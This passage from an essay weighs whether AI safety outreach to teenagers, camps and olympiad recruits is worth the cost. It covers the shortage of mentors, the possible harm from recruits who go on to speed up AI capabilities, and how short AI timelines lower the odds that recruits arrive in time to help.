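The formula assumes that every additional researcher adds a whole researcher's work. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research programmes in 2026, while the field is mainly short of experienced mentors, managers and grantmakers. Many newcomers may therefore take jobs that others would have done just as well. One reader of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* expects donations from Anthropic's staff to make money much more plentiful and good people the scarce resource again.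 More money could create more jobs for newcomers, but it would not give them the experience that managers need.

The formula also leaves out harm. A commenter who appears to work at MATS said that its alumni hold eight safety jobs for every job making AI more capable. The commenter guessed that one ordinary safety researcher offsets about 100 ordinary researchers making AI more capable, but considered ten plausible too. These ratios may not hold for olympiad winners, since an exceptional recruit can also do exceptional harm.

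Another commenter thought that recruitment by people worried about AI had probably done much more harm than good so far, if it is blamed for the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Bergal replied that it must then also be credited with the whole movement concerned with catastrophic risk. She thought that without that movement, the world would be facing the same dangers with less preparation. She also argued that so much money now flows into AI that a few more recruits can hardly speed up its development. This last argument defends future recruitment better than past recruitment, because the early companies were founded when the field was much smaller.

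### Will there be time?

Someone who attends a camp at 17 in summer 2026 will probably finish a first degree in 2030 or 2031, and a doctorate several years after that. Nanda started his first safety internship three or four years after ESPR. AI may improve a great deal in that time. OpenAI's model reached the gold-medal standard on the 2025 IMO problems, and Tsimerman expects AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years.

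One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* expects AI to outperform the best human experts by 2028. The commenter argued that perhaps half of the people who start studying AI safety in the next year will never catch up with the research ability of the latest models, so recruiters should already be spending less on the early stages, which include school outreach. Vollmer gave a similar reason for closing Atlas in 2023.

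Bergal (who posts as abergal) was asked whether short AI timelines favour direct work over recruitment. She answered that they "somewhat" weaken the case for recruiting much younger groups, such as high-school students. She was not worried about older people, because she had often seen them, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved.

A funder can include this risk in the cost formula by multiplying the number of additional researchers by the chance that they will arrive in time to be useful. If that chance is 50%, the camp that produced an additional researcher for $250,000 costs $500,000 for each one who arrives in time. If the chance is 20%, the cost is $1.25 million. The cost rises much less for a programme for doctoral students who can start next year.

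Other commenters were more hopeful about newcomers. One told Bergal that some high-school students also do useful work in under a year. That is surely true of a few, and it favours choosing students who can already program and have read about AI, but a camp can't budget as if every student will be that fast. Another commenter, answering the one with the 2028 forecast, wrote that newcomers don't need five years of research experience, especially now that AI models can fill the gaps in their knowledge. This helps for a while, but the models also get better at doing the work without the newcomers. The reply was that people with too little background would end up managing AI agents, a job that another agent could soon do.

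A more interesting argument is that people should plan for the futures in which they can still make a difference. If AI overtakes researchers in 2028, a camp in 2026 will hardly matter. If governments or companies slow AI down, a generation that understands the danger could be valuable for many more years. OpenAI has already stopped training its most advanced models once, so a slowdown is at least possible.

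The argument shows that school outreach still has some value, but not that it is the best use of the money. A funder could spend the same sum on university students or working engineers, who could help in both the fast and the slow future. To prefer teenagers, the funder has to believe that they are a much better investment in the slow future, either because they cost less to reach or because nobody will be able to reach them later. Tsimerman changed direction at 38, which is some evidence that people can still be reached later.

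University organisers face a milder version of the same choice. In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, a University of Chicago organiser writes that the students most eager to have an impact soon tend to drop out, as three there have done. For those who stay, the organiser thinks it makes sense to plan for a world that lasts at least five more years, but admits to being biased by a belief that AI will take longer than most others expect. Camps should be even more careful, because a 17-year-old who drops out of school over a forecast will suffer most of the harm if it is wrong.

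The most convincing reply is that much of the useful work is not research. One commenter argued that people in AI safety do most good by helping others understand the situation and what could be done about it. Even the commenter with the 2028 forecast agreed that the worry about automation applies much less to policy and communication. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* advises organisers to steer technically skilled students towards governance if they can't contribute to technical safety within three years, as would be the case for most 17-year-olds.

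This reply supports school outreach but weakens the case for recruiting through olympiads. A recruiter who wants future policy advisers and writers has little reason to start with a list of mathematics medallists, since the contests don't test clear writing or an understanding of government.
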